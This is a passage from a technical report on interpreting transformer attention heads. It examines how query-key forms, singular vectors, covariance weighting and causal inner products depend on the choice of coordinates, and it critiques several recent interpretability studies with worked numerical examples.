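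For example, let B = diag(2, 1) and C = diag(1, 9). Then C^(1/2) B C^(1/2) = diag(2, 9), and the variance of the score is 4 + 81 = 85. The change of coordinates A = diag(1, 1/3) from an earlier section turns this B into diag(2, 9), which reverses the ranking of its directions. It also turns C into the identity, so the weighted singular values are still 2 and 9.

The calculation is cheap, because the nonzero eigenvalues of C B C B^T are also those of

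(W_Q C W_Q^T)(W_K C W_K^T),

the covariance of the head's queries times the covariance of its keys. In GPT-2 small these are 64 by 64 matrices. The head-space freedom doesn't affect the eigenvalues of their product either.

Tokens from the same text aren't independent, so tr(C B C B^T) is not exactly the variance of the scores a head computes in use. Adding the same amount to every source token's score doesn't change the softmax output, so it is right to subtract the mean from y. But subtracting the mean from x would hide a head's constant preference for certain source tokens. Replacing the first C in the trace with E[x x^T] keeps that preference, and E[x x^T] changes with the coordinates in the same way as C.

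### The price of using data

The result depends on the dataset as well as the model. The head B = diag(2, 1) responds most strongly to the second coordinate on text where C = diag(1, 9), but to the first on text where C is the identity. Two people studying the same head, one on computer code and the other on novels, could therefore rank its directions differently and both be right about their own data.

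C also can't show that the weights encode a common metric. All the heads in a layer read the same activations, so they would share C even if their weights were random. Each layer has its own C.

The weights could still have adapted to C, and an analyst could test this with the random rotations from the previous section. If replacing each B by R^T B R consistently raised or lowered the variance of the scores, training must have oriented the heads relative to the activations. This wouldn't show that the same directions are orthogonal for every head.

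Covariance weighting does solve one practical problem, which is that the largest singular value of B can come from directions that text never produces. Weighting by C discounts those directions, and a coordinate that is always large but never varies contributes nothing. The method also works when C has no inverse, as happens after LayerNorm removes the mean, because it uses only C^(1/2).

### Readouts and patterns

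The direction that detects a feature is usually not the direction in which the model writes it. Haufe and colleagues made this distinction in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings, where they called the second direction a pattern. For a readout w, the pattern is the average change in the activation when w^T x rises by one. Linear regression gives it as

Cov(x, w^T x) / Var(w^T x) = C w / (w^T C w).

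Apart from its length, this is the vector M^(-1) w with M = C^(-1). The covariance therefore turns readouts into activations.

Suppose a model writes two features along (1, 0) and (1, 1), with independent strengths s_1 and s_2 of variance 1. The activation is x = (s_1 + s_2, s_2), and its covariance is C = [2 1; 1 1]. To recover s_1, a head has to subtract the second coordinate from the first, so its readout is (1, −1). This readout gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Multiplying it by C gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), the direction along which the model writes the first feature.

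Under the dot product, the readout (1, −1) is 45 degrees from the feature it detects and perpendicular to (1, 1), the feature it must not respond to. An analyst who mistook the readout for the feature and added (1, −1) to an activation would raise s_1 by 2 and lower s_2 by 1.

### What an ideally trained head's singular vectors are

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, prove a theorem with the same structure. In their setting, each attending token is a sum of features f_i, each source token is a sum of features g_j, and every feature is present independently with probability p. The head should attend when f_1 is in the attending token and g_1 is in the source token. Write Σ_Q for the sum of f_i f_i^T over all features, and Σ_K for the same sum over the g_j. Training then has a unique best solution,

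B = α (Σ_Q^(-1) f_1)(Σ_K^(-1) g_1)^T,

where α is a positive number. This form has rank one, so its singular vectors are Σ_Q^(-1) f_1 and Σ_K^(-1) g_1, scaled to unit length. The covariance of the attending tokens is p(1 − p)Σ_Q, so these vectors are the inverse covariance applied to the features. With the two features of the example, the theorem gives the readout (1, −1).

The proof compares the trained head with a target head. The loss is lowest when the two heads produce the same attention weights for every set of tokens. Their scores can then differ only by an amount that is the same for all source tokens, so x^T (B − B_target)(y − y') = 0 for every attending token x and every pair of source tokens y and y'. Because the tokens vary in every direction, B must equal B_target.

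The inverse covariance comes from the target, which Franco and colleagues define by the formula above. The theorem therefore shows that training would reproduce such a head, but it doesn't show that every head that detects f_1 and g_1 must have this form. The formula is still a reasonable choice, because with α = 1 it is the least-squares approximation to a head that scores the pair (f_1, g_1) as 1 and every other pair as 0. Such a head is generally impossible with more features than dimensions. One can check the approximation by setting the derivative of the squared error to zero.

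A change of coordinates turns Σ_Q^(-1) f_1 into A^(-T) Σ_Q^(-1) f_1, which is how a readout should transform. The dot product is needed only to measure the angle between a singular vector and a feature. Franco and colleagues show that this angle is zero when Σ_Q and Σ_K are multiples of the identity, which they call isotropy. But any set of features that spans the stream is isotropic in some coordinates, so isotropy describes how the features lie in the stored coordinates.

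They also bound the angle for features that are nearly isotropic. Let e be the largest relative deviation of Σ_Q and Σ_K from a multiple of the identity, measured by the largest singular value. If the deviation is the same for both matrices, the bound is informative only for e below about 0.11. They estimate e at between 10 and 55 in GPT-2 small, using the features of a sparse autoencoder, so the guarantee doesn't apply there. In toy experiments, however, they found good alignment well beyond the range the guarantee covers.

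With several feature pairs, the ordinary SVD can mix them, while the covariance-weighted one may still separate them. In an example derived here, a head matches the feature (1, 0) with itself at strength 2 and (1, 1) with itself at strength 1. The readouts are (1, −1) and (0, 1), so

B = 2 (1, −1)(1, −1)^T + (0, 1)(0, 1)^T = [2 −2; −2 3].

The shear in an earlier section produced this form from diag(2, 1). Its leading singular vector is proportional to (1, −1.28), which is 52 degrees from the first feature, and multiplying it by C only reduces the angle to 21 degrees. The weighted decomposition instead uses the eigenvectors of C B = [2 −1; 0 1], which are exactly the two features, (1, 0) and (1, 1), with eigenvalues 2 and 1. It recovers them because the features are uncorrelated and there are no more of them than dimensions. With more features than dimensions, no inner product can make them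 all orthogonal.

### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues' causal inner product starts from the model's output. The score of an output token is λ^T γ, where λ is the context vector, the model's final activation, and γ is the token's vector from the output matrix W_U. In the terms used here, γ is a readout on λ.

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can change on its own, such as whether a word refers to a man or a woman. They assume that the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point in one direction, γ_W. This direction measures the concept in a context vector. Adding another vector, λ_W, to the context vector changes the concept without changing unrelated ones. So γ_W serves as a readout and λ_W as a pattern.

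Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The concepts "English to French" and "English to Russian" are not separable. A causal inner product is one that makes the vectors γ_W and γ_Z orthogonal for any two separable concepts W and Z. Park and colleagues prove that, given enough separable concepts to form a basis, such an inner product turns each γ_W into the corresponding λ_W.

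To estimate the inner product without listing thousands of concepts, they assume that a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary has uncorrelated values on any two separable concepts. For instance, learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption can hold for a word list even where it fails for running text. Under this assumption, the covariance of the token vectors, Cov(γ), determines the inner product up to d positive numbers.

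These d numbers correspond to the axis lengths that joint diagonalisation does not determine. Orthogonality imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions on a matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, leaving d undetermined. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and set them all to 1. The inner product of two token vectors γ and γ' is then γ^T Cov(γ)^(-1) γ'.

Lengths of readouts use M^(-1), so on the residual stream this choice corresponds to M = Cov(γ). The inner product x^T Cov(γ) y is the covariance, over a randomly drawn token, of the output scores that x and y produce. An activation is long under this M if the scores it produces vary widely across tokens.

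The activations and the vocabulary can give inner products whose matrices are inverses of each other. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score them. Suppose these vectors have covariance C = diag(4, 1/4) over tokens drawn uniformly, ignoring position embeddings and normalisation. Treating them as activations gives M = C^(-1) = diag(1/4, 4), while treating them as readouts gives M = C = diag(4, 1/4). The two agree up to scale only if C is a multiple of the identity.

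Guda found in 2026 that, in deeper layers, the vector of the token a model predicts lies about 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of activation variance, averaged over depth. This fits the idea that the directions in which activations vary most are not those that matter most for the output. But the angle is computed from the dot product of a readout vector with activation directions, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

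### Does whitening make concepts orthogonal anyway?

Park and colleagues tested their inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, plurals, capitalisation, gender and language pairs. They estimated each concept's vector by averaging the differences over word pairs. Most concept vectors were nearly orthogonal, while those of related concepts, such as the verb forms, had larger inner products. Capitalisation also overlapped with several language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

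They then used the inner product to steer the model. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding enough of the gender vector λ_W to the context vector changed the most likely word to "queen". In a similar test, adding this vector raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the score of "King" relative to "king".

The steering results show that the vectors work, but they don't test orthogonality independently (derived here). Adding αλ_W to the context vector changes log P(King)/P(king) by αλ_W^T (γ(King) − γ(king)). Since λ_W = Cov(γ)^(-1) γ_W, this change is α times the causal inner product of the gender vector and the capitalisation difference for that pair of words. If the inner product is near zero, the steering vector must have little effect on capitalisation.

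Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this near-orthogonality would appear for almost any concepts. Using Cov(γ)^(-1) whitens the token vectors, giving them equal variance in every direction. If the stream has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and then any concepts invented from separate sets of words are orthogonal too. Real vocabularies have more tokens than the stream has dimensions, but even random vectors in d dimensions have cosines of only about 1/√d.

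Golechha and colleagues tested later work that applied the same inner product to hierarchies of concepts in Gemma-2B, such as mammals within animals. They ran that work's code on categories of emotions and on nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Both kinds of category showed the same orthogonality as the animals. The original categories also showed it when a random matrix replaced the trained token vectors.

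For individual tokens, whitening forces the result on average even if the vectors aren't random (derived here). Let Γ be the d by V matrix of centred token vectors. Up to scale, the whitened dot products are the entries of Γ^T (ΓΓ^T)^(-1) Γ. This matrix equals its own square, so its squared entries add up to its trace, which is d. If all whitened tokens have the same length, the mean squared cosine between two different tokens is therefore

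(V − d) / (d(V − 1)).

For LLaMA-2 7B, with V = 32,000 and d = 4,096, this is a typical cosine of about 0.015, whatever the model learned.

Whitening alone doesn't produce the larger inner products between related concepts, so they are better evidence of learned structure, although shared words might also produce them. If two verb concepts both subtract the base form, as in "accepts" minus "accept" and "accepting" minus "accept", their cosine is 0.5 even when the three token vectors are orthogonal and have equal length. A fair control would keep the pattern of shared words and shuffle the words within it.

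Golechha and colleagues also found that words for joy were uncorrelated with sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The researchers they criticised have replied that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two needn't be opposed under a causal inner product. Those researchers also shared results with stronger shuffled controls. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) later applied the method to 28 bilingual contrasts in three models and found the languages largely separable. That supports the choice of M only to the extent that the languages separate more than arbitrary groups of words do after whitening.

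The causal inner product may not suit attention heads, even if it is right for the output. Park and colleagues say that their work covers neither a model's parameters nor its intermediate layers. Applying the inner product to heads would be easy to test, because Cov(γ) is computed from W_U without any fitting to the heads. An analyst could rescale the resulting matrix M to determinant 1, compare f(M) with f(I) over all the heads, and then use the same M to measure whether the heads read from separate subspaces.

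### Scoring pairs of known features

An analyst who already has feature vectors needs no M to ask how a head uses them, because the score f^T B g of an attending feature f against a source feature g is, as shown earlier, the same in all coordinates. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, apply this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They write each activation as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, a bias and an error. If feature f_i has strength a_i in the attending token and g_j has strength b_j in the source token, the head's score is

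x^T B y = Σ a_i b_j f_i^T B g_j + terms for the biases and errors.

These QK attributions add up exactly to the score, and the analyst examines the largest ones. Kamath and colleagues replace normalisation with a linear approximation at the activation being analysed.

In one example, the model was asked whether bananas are yellow. The yellow and banana features added to the score in "concordance" heads and reduced it in "discordance" heads. Replacing yellow with red reversed the signs. Strengthening a red feature and weakening a yellow one, only in the queries of these heads, changed the answer from yes to no. This intervention supports the attributions because it tests what the heads do with the features.

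Kamath and colleagues add that the difference is visible without features, since the eigenvalues of B are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. But these eigenvalues depend on the coordinates, as shown earlier, unlike the signs of the feature scores.

The attributions explain the scores but not the competition between tokens in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the contributions at other tokens, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

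The search for features also depends on a metric, because a sparse autoencoder measures its reconstruction error with the dot product. In an example derived here, the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one feature may be active, and x = (3, 2). The error has length 2 with the first feature and length 3 with the second, so the autoencoder uses the first. If By = (1, 1), the score is 5, of which 3 comes from the feature and 2 from the error.

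If the second coordinate is now measured in units a third as large, the activation becomes (3, 6), the second feature (0, 3) and the readout (1, 1/3). The score is still 5, but omitting the second feature now gives an error of length 6, so the autoencoder picks that feature instead. The second feature then contributes 2 to the score and the error contributes 3. Each attribution is correct for the features it uses, but the choice of features depended on M.

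### Learning features from the attention pattern

Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, avoid this by changing the loss. They train two networks with sparse features, one to produce the queries of all the heads in a layer and one to produce the keys. They compare the resulting attention patterns with the original patterns using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, instead of comparing the queries and keys with the originals by squared error.

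Because the networks are judged only on the attention pattern, they could learn queries and keys in the wrong head-space coordinates and still match it perfectly. To prevent this, Wynrow and Sharkey add two losses that pair the learned keys with the model's queries and the learned queries with the model's keys. These losses also compare attention patterns, so they fix the head-space coordinates without using an inner product.

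A second step learns which pairs of features matter by training a mask that sets most pairs' contributions to zero. In three layers of GPT-2 small, each network had 2,400 features, which gives about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head. The mask kept only 25,000 to 51,000 of them, and the attention patterns remained accurate. This reduction is less impressive than it looks, because 80 to 95% of the features never became active. Among the active features, the mask removed 80 to 90% of the combinations.

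Wynrow said that in a brief comparison, networks trained on squared error needed about 16,000 features to reproduce the patterns comparably well. The networks in this comparison were probably not optimally trained, but the gap suggests that much of the variance in queries and keys doesn't affect attention. If so, covariance weighting would also count variance that doesn't affect attention, since it includes differences between scores that the softmax reduces to almost nothing.

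As with QK diagonalization, the optimiser and the initial weights could still make the features a run finds depend on the coordinates. Wynrow and Sharkey's raw table of feature scores also assumes features of unit length. They don't use it to rank feature pairs, partly because features can be much stronger or weaker in real text.

### Contrasting matched and unmatched pairs

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no dictionary, but the analyst has to choose a feature in advance. For each query q they take a key k_+ that matches it on the feature and a key k_− that doesn't, with everything else held constant. They then compute

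Δ = E[q k_+^T] − E[q k_−^T],

an n by n matrix. Other features contribute equally to both averages and cancel. If the matrices F and H write the feature's value z into the attending and source activations, what remains is

Δ = W_Q F K H^T W_K^T,

where K is the average of z z'^T over matched pairs minus its average over unmatched pairs, and z' is the value in the source token. Lee and colleagues take the SVD of Δ. They estimate the feature's rank as the number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the squared Frobenius norm, and use the leading singular vectors as bases for the feature in query space and key space.

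They tested the method on single heads that had to find a source token by two hidden variables. With head dimensions of 8 and 16, the method recovered the correct ranks as long as the two variables together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. Swapping two keys' components in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping their components in random subspaces of the same size moved much less. When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered the ranks.

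Lee and colleagues examined heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, had rank 1. Swapping keys within the five-dimensional space they span moved much, but not all, of the attention to an item of another category.

They also gave the model lists of objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held a given object. Some heads found the box partly by its place in the list, using a feature of rank 2 or 3, and partly by the object's identity, using a feature of rank 9 or 10. Swapping both components moved most of the attention, while swapping random subspaces of the same ranks had a negligible effect. They ran the same tests on a second model, Qwen3-4B.

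The method uses only queries and keys, which do not change when the residual stream's coordinates change. Changing coordinates in head space does affect the method (derived here). When queries become Lq and keys become L^(-T) k, Δ becomes L Δ L^(-1). This can change the singular values of Δ, but its exact rank and eigenvalues stay the same. The spaces of queries and keys that Δ picks out also stay the same, once converted to the new coordinates.

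The 99% rule can therefore give different ranks for the same head. If Δ = diag(1, 0.2), the first singular value captures 96% of the squared norm, so the rule gives rank 2. With L = [1 3; 0 1], Δ becomes [1 −2.4; 0 0.2]. The first singular value then captures more than 99.9%, so the rule gives rank 1. Llama uses RoPE, which allows fewer matrices L, but matrices that scale the planes by different factors still change the singular values.

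An alternative is to use the eigenvalues of Δ, which add up to its trace, E[q^T k_+] − E[q^T k_−]. The trace is how much higher the head scores matched keys than unmatched ones on average, before the division by √n. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2 in both coordinate systems.

The swaps also depend on the head-space coordinates, because Lee and colleagues isolate a key's component by orthogonal projection. When Δ can be diagonalised, an analyst can instead split each key into a part in the feature's key space and a part that scores zero against every query in the feature's query space. This split uses only query-key scores, so it is the same for every choice of L.

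## What do measurements on trained models show?

Several readings based on the dot product of the stored coordinates have succeeded, which suggests that this dot product is related to how heads work. In 2022, researchers multiplied the singular vectors of a language model's weight matrices by the output matrix to see which tokens each vector favoured. Many vectors gave lists of related words. Removing one direction mainly affected tokens with similar meanings, although it was hard to change the model's final output because many layers did similar work.

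Franco and colleagues summarise later work that applied the SVD to attention heads. Merullo and others found in 2024 that layers communicate through low-rank subspaces defined by the singular vectors of their heads. Ahmad and others reported in 2025 that one head can carry out several independent computations, and that intervening along individual singular directions can activate or suppress them. So at least some of the directions that the dot product picks out affect what the model does, though another inner product might pick out better ones.

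### Features and singular vectors in a toy model

Franco and colleagues built a model small enough to show both the features and the singular vectors. It starts with an autoencoder that stores 20 features as vectors w_i in 10 dimensions. Each input gives some of the features random strengths, and the activation r is the sum of their vectors weighted by those strengths. The model then estimates the strength of feature i as w_i^T r plus a bias, with negative results set to zero. Without an attention head, training arranges the feature vectors in ten pairs of opposites, with each pair at right angles to the others.

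They then added a head and trained it to attend when w_0 was in the attending token and w_1 was in the source token. After training, B had a single large singular value, and its singular vectors lined up with w_0 and w_1. These two features also became orthogonal to all the others. In a larger run, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond with different strengths to 20 pairs of features. All 40 features lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values reflected the target strengths. In a run with four pairs, the first left singular vector settled at around step 1,500 and the second at around step 4,000. The second feature then shifted abruptly to line up with the second singular vector.

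Franco and colleagues attribute the orthogonality to the autoencoder, because overlapping features make strengths harder to recover. But this explanation relies on the design choice to use w_i both to write feature i and to read it out, which amounts to setting M = I.

If the model had a separate readout r_i for each feature, the loss would depend only on the products r_i^T w_j and the scores w_i^T B w_j, and neither changes under an invertible change of coordinates (this argument is derived here). Shearing any solution with orthogonal features would therefore give solutions with the same loss whose features are not orthogonal and don't match the singular vectors.

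The toy model therefore shows that a head can come to use an inner product that another part of the model already uses, but not that transformers contain such a part. Transformer layers have separate weights for reading and writing. The normaliser uses the dot product, but only to set a scale factor for each token.

Franco and colleagues could check both the dot product and an inner product based on the features' covariance in only one setting, where they froze the features, made their directions increasingly uneven, and trained only the head. The dot product worked fairly well. Even close to the greatest unevenness they had estimated for GPT-2, the mean cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 (an angle of about 41 degrees). Multiplying the singular vectors by the features' covariance, as their theorem suggests, improved the alignment significantly.

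### Sparse scores in GPT-2 and Pythia

Nobody knows the features of a real model in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. The SVD of B splits a head's score into terms σ_i (x^T u_i)(v_i^T y), one for each pair of singular vectors. If the two tokens contain only a few features that the head uses, and they align with singular vectors, then a few terms should make up most of the score. Because the softmax cancels any amount shared by all source tokens' scores, Franco and colleagues decomposed the difference between one source token's score and the average score of the others.

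They did this for Pythia-160M, a small language model with publicly available checkpoints from throughout its training. They used prompts from the indirect object identification task, as Adhikari did, and looked only at heads and token pairs that earlier researchers had linked to this task. The terms became sparser during training, until one to four were typically enough to reach the full score difference, though some heads showed no strong sparsity. In GPT-2, on 128 prompts, a few terms were also enough for most heads.

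The number of terms can exaggerate the effect because terms can be negative. Franco and colleagues count the fewest terms whose sum equals or exceeds the total. If the terms are 5, −4, 3 and −3, the total is 1, so the count is one even though all four terms are large. Their other measure avoids this problem by dividing the square of the mean absolute term by the mean squared term. It equals 1 when all terms have the same nonzero magnitude and 1/n when only one of n terms is nonzero. This measure also fell during Pythia's training.

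As a control, they randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values. The measure then no longer fell, so a few large singular values can't explain the original fall. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values. This could happen if the activations are large in directions where the head's weights are small. The dot product might then pick out useful directions but give them the wrong lengths.

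Training made the terms sparser when it could have left them spread out, and this is evidence in favour of the dot product. If the dot product were far from the inner product that heads use, the singular vectors should mix features together, and the terms should spread out.

However, the control replaces each head with a different one that has the same singular values, rather than decomposing the same head under another inner product. The two methods can give different results, as the form B = diag(2, 1) from an earlier section shows. The table gives the two terms of the score of x against itself, first under the dot product and then under the sheared inner product from that section.

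| Activation x | Score | Terms under the dot product | Terms under the sheared inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1.73 and 0.27 |
| (1.78, −1) | 7.34 | 6.34 and 1 | 7.34 and 0 |

Each inner product gives sparse terms for some activations, so finding out which one suits a trained model would require computing the sparsity of the same heads on the same tokens under several choices of M. Franco and colleagues used only M = I on the real models. They note that they analyzed only single heads, and they leave open how a model allocates features across many heads.

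The one observation they cite about several heads, from their own earlier work, is that some singular vectors are nearly identical across heads. Readouts that are exactly identical stay identical in all coordinates, but nearly identical ones may not stay close. Two readouts with a cosine of 0.99 are 8 degrees apart, but a change of coordinates that stretches readouts tenfold in one direction can move them 71 degrees apart.

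### Overlap between heads' subspaces

The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues used to find induction heads, gives more weight to directions with large singular values. A few strong directions can therefore hide how much two heads' subspaces overlap as a whole. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, replace it with a measure that treats all of a head's directions equally. If θ_1, …, θ_n are the principal angles between two n-dimensional subspaces, the projection kernel is

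cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + … + cos² θ_n.

The overlap measure is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and n when they are the same. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, the approximation gives a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. The head-space freedom leaves row spaces unchanged, so it doesn't affect the measure.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the kernel on heads whose roles researchers already knew. In a two-layer model, it was large only for the two pairs that link a head attending to the previous token with the top induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs and relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

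In GPT-2 small, they compared the output weights of earlier heads with the query, key and value weights of later ones. They ranked all the pairs of heads by similarity and checked whether the top pairs contained heads known to take part in indirect object identification. Of the model's 144 heads, 36 are known to take part in this task. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the query, key and value comparisons. A perfect ranking would score 1.

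| Measure | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition score | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Composition score of two single weight matrices | 0.303 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Linear CKA | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

The projection kernel has the best average score in all three models, but it doesn't have the best score in every comparison. For output and value weights in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.289, compared with 0.428 for Procrustes similarity. The heads' labels come from what the heads do on prompts, not from angles between weights, so this is a fair test of whether the angles carry useful information.

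Yamagiwa and colleagues also used the kernel to find that one head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small, L4H7, overlaps strongly with many earlier and later heads. They guessed that it attends mostly to the current token and passes that token's information on, and its attention patterns confirmed that it attends to the current token.

They also report that the projection kernel and the composition score disagree about which pairs are most similar. The rank correlation is between 0.84 and 0.89 over all pairs, but between −0.25 and 0.19 for pairs in the top 3% of either measure. Part of this drop comes from selecting pairs this way, because the selection can include pairs that score high on one measure and much lower on the other, but it excludes pairs that score low on both. This weakens the correlation even between closely related measures.

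Every measure in the table uses the dot product. Yamagiwa and colleagues criticise the composition score because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two weight matrices changes the score, even though it preserves their product. But the projection kernel changes too, as an example with d = 2 and n = 1 shows (derived here). Suppose an earlier head writes along (1, 0) and a later head has the query readout (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so the kernel is 0.5. Under A = diag(1, 1/3), the written vector is still (1, 0) but the readout becomes (1, 3), so the kernel falls to 0.1 even though the later head's query is unchanged.

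Some extreme values of the kernel don't depend on the coordinates. A kernel of 0 between output and query weights means that the later head's query weights map everything the earlier head writes to zero, which is true in any coordinates. A kernel of n between two heads' query weights means that their rows span the same space, which is also true in any coordinates. But a kernel of 0 between two heads' query weights depends on M because, as shown earlier, suitable coordinates can make all the query subspaces of a layer orthogonal.

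When Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weights of the same type, the projection kernel ranked a pair of heads from the same functional class above another pair about 81% of the time. Heads with similar functions therefore tend to have overlapping subspaces under the dot product. This overlap would hold in any coordinates if it came from readouts that the heads share exactly. But a kernel value of 8 could mean eight shared dimensions, or 64 principal angles of about 69 degrees and no shared dimensions. Reporting each angle would distinguish these cases.

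Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of heads doesn't account for normalisation, whose gains can change the angles between heads in different layers. The study is still good evidence that angles in the stored coordinates are useful, but it compares ways of measuring overlap under only one inner product. Repeating it with M set to the inverse covariance of the activations, or fitted to other heads, would show whether the ranking improves.

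### Comparing whole forms

We can also compare heads by treating each B as a long list of numbers, rather than by comparing the subspaces the heads read from. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) do this in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* to see whether heads that share weights stay different from one another. In their design, all the heads in a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix, and each head adds its own low-rank correction. This reduces the memory needed to generate text. They trained models with 128 million to 6.3 billion parameters and compared their design with standard attention and several other memory-saving methods.

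To measure diversity, O'Neill and colleagues compute the cosine between the forms of every pair of heads in a layer,

tr(B_g^T B_h) / (‖B_g‖ ‖B_h‖).

They then find the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines and convert them into an effective number of independent heads. This equals the number of heads, H, if all the eigenvalues are equal, and 1 if all the forms are the same up to scale. They repeat the calculation after centring, which removes the average form. The table gives the results, as a percentage of H, for their models with 2.5 billion parameters and 18 heads per layer.

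| Type of attention | Before centring | After centring | After centring, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.9% | 94.0% | 99.5% |
| Common matrices with low-rank corrections | 98.3% | 93.5% | 99.0% |
| Grouped-query | 95.4% | 91.7% | 97.1% |
| Multi-head latent | 92.7% | 91.6% | 97.0% |
| Multi-query (one set of keys for all heads) | 86.2% | 91.0% | 96.4% |

The last column, calculated for this report, accounts for the dimension that centring removes. With 18 heads, the effective number can be at most 17, or 94.4% of H, and standard attention comes very close to that. In the smaller models with six heads, the maximum is 83.3%, and standard attention reaches 82.4%.

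We should expect nearly orthogonal forms by default, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence of shared projections in BERT. If we rotate two d by d forms at random and independently on each side, the typical cosine between them is 1/d (derived here). The 2.5-billion-parameter models have d = 2,304, which gives a cosine of about 0.0004. Random heads would therefore also score close to 100% before centring.

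Orthogonal forms don't rule out sharing either. For example, diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) have a cosine of 0 but are diagonal in the same basis. Heads that read from orthogonal query subspaces also have orthogonal forms.

This measure responds little to shared keys. In the multi-query models, all heads use the same key readouts, yet after centring, these models score only three points below standard attention. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to heads compensating for the common keys with more varied queries. But random queries would already be varied enough, because with a common key matrix and independent random query matrices, the typical cosine between two forms is at most 1/√d, or about 0.02. The multi-query models' score of 86.2% before centring therefore suggests that their queries have something in common too.

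O'Neill and colleagues call their measure gauge-invariant because the head-space freedom doesn't affect it, but it depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. For example, the change of coordinates A = diag(1, 1/3) turns the forms diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) into diag(1, 9) and diag(1, −9). Their cosine changes from 0 to about −0.98, and the effective number of heads before centring falls from 2 to about 1.07. B also doesn't fully determine the scores in these models, because each head normalises its queries and keys before comparing them.

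The design itself provides some evidence that doesn't depend on coordinates. If the corrections have rank r, the key weights of any two heads share at least n − 2r independent readouts, because neither head's correction affects the corresponding directions in head space (derived here). O'Neill and colleagues recommend an r between 0.36n and 0.43n, so any two heads share at least 14% of their key readouts. Their 2.5-billion-parameter model reached a test loss of 2.376, slightly better than 2.389 for standard attention. Heads can therefore share some readouts exactly without making the model worse. But the architecture forces this sharing, so the result doesn't show that ordinary heads learn to share readouts. Shared readouts also don't determine an inner product.

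### Symmetry and direction

An inner product gives the same value when its two arguments are swapped, so one way to compare a query-key form with an inner product is to measure how close it is to symmetric. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) argue in *The underlying structures of self-attention* that the degree of symmetry depends on the training objective. Encoder models such as BERT learn to fill in missing tokens from the text on both sides, while decoder models such as GPT learn to predict each token from earlier ones.

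Their argument starts from the gradient. When the model uses token j to predict token i, training changes the query-key matrix by a multiple of x_i x_j^T, where x_i and x_j are the two tokens' activations. In an encoder, i can also help to predict j, which adds a multiple of x_j x_i^T. If the two multiples are about equal, the changes add up to a nearly symmetric matrix. Encoders predict only some of the tokens in each text, and Saponati and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the changes pair up. In a decoder, only earlier tokens help to predict later ones. They argue that this produces a few columns with very large norms, since tokens play different roles as context and as targets.

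They tested this with two scores. The first compares the symmetric part S of a matrix with its antisymmetric part T:

(‖S‖² − ‖T‖²) / (‖S‖² + ‖T‖²).

The first score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. The paper's printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which doesn't fit the range it gives. The second score, called directionality, measures whether the unusually large norms occur mostly among the rows or the columns.

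Encoders were more symmetric than decoders in many families of language models, including BERT, ModernBERT, GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral, and in models for images and audio. Decoders had higher directionality. When Saponati and colleagues trained 12-layer models themselves, the same differences emerged during training. The decoders' matrices had almost no symmetry, and those in the middle layers were strongly antisymmetric.

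They also tested whether symmetry helps by initializing encoders with symmetric query-key matrices. In a four-layer model trained on Wikipedia, this lowered the final loss from 0.984 to 0.812. In 12-layer models, it lowered the loss only from 0.256 to 0.247 on Wikipedia and raised it slightly, from 1.419 to 1.430, on a dataset of online comments. The matrices became less symmetric during training but ended up more symmetric than those in models with ordinary initialization.

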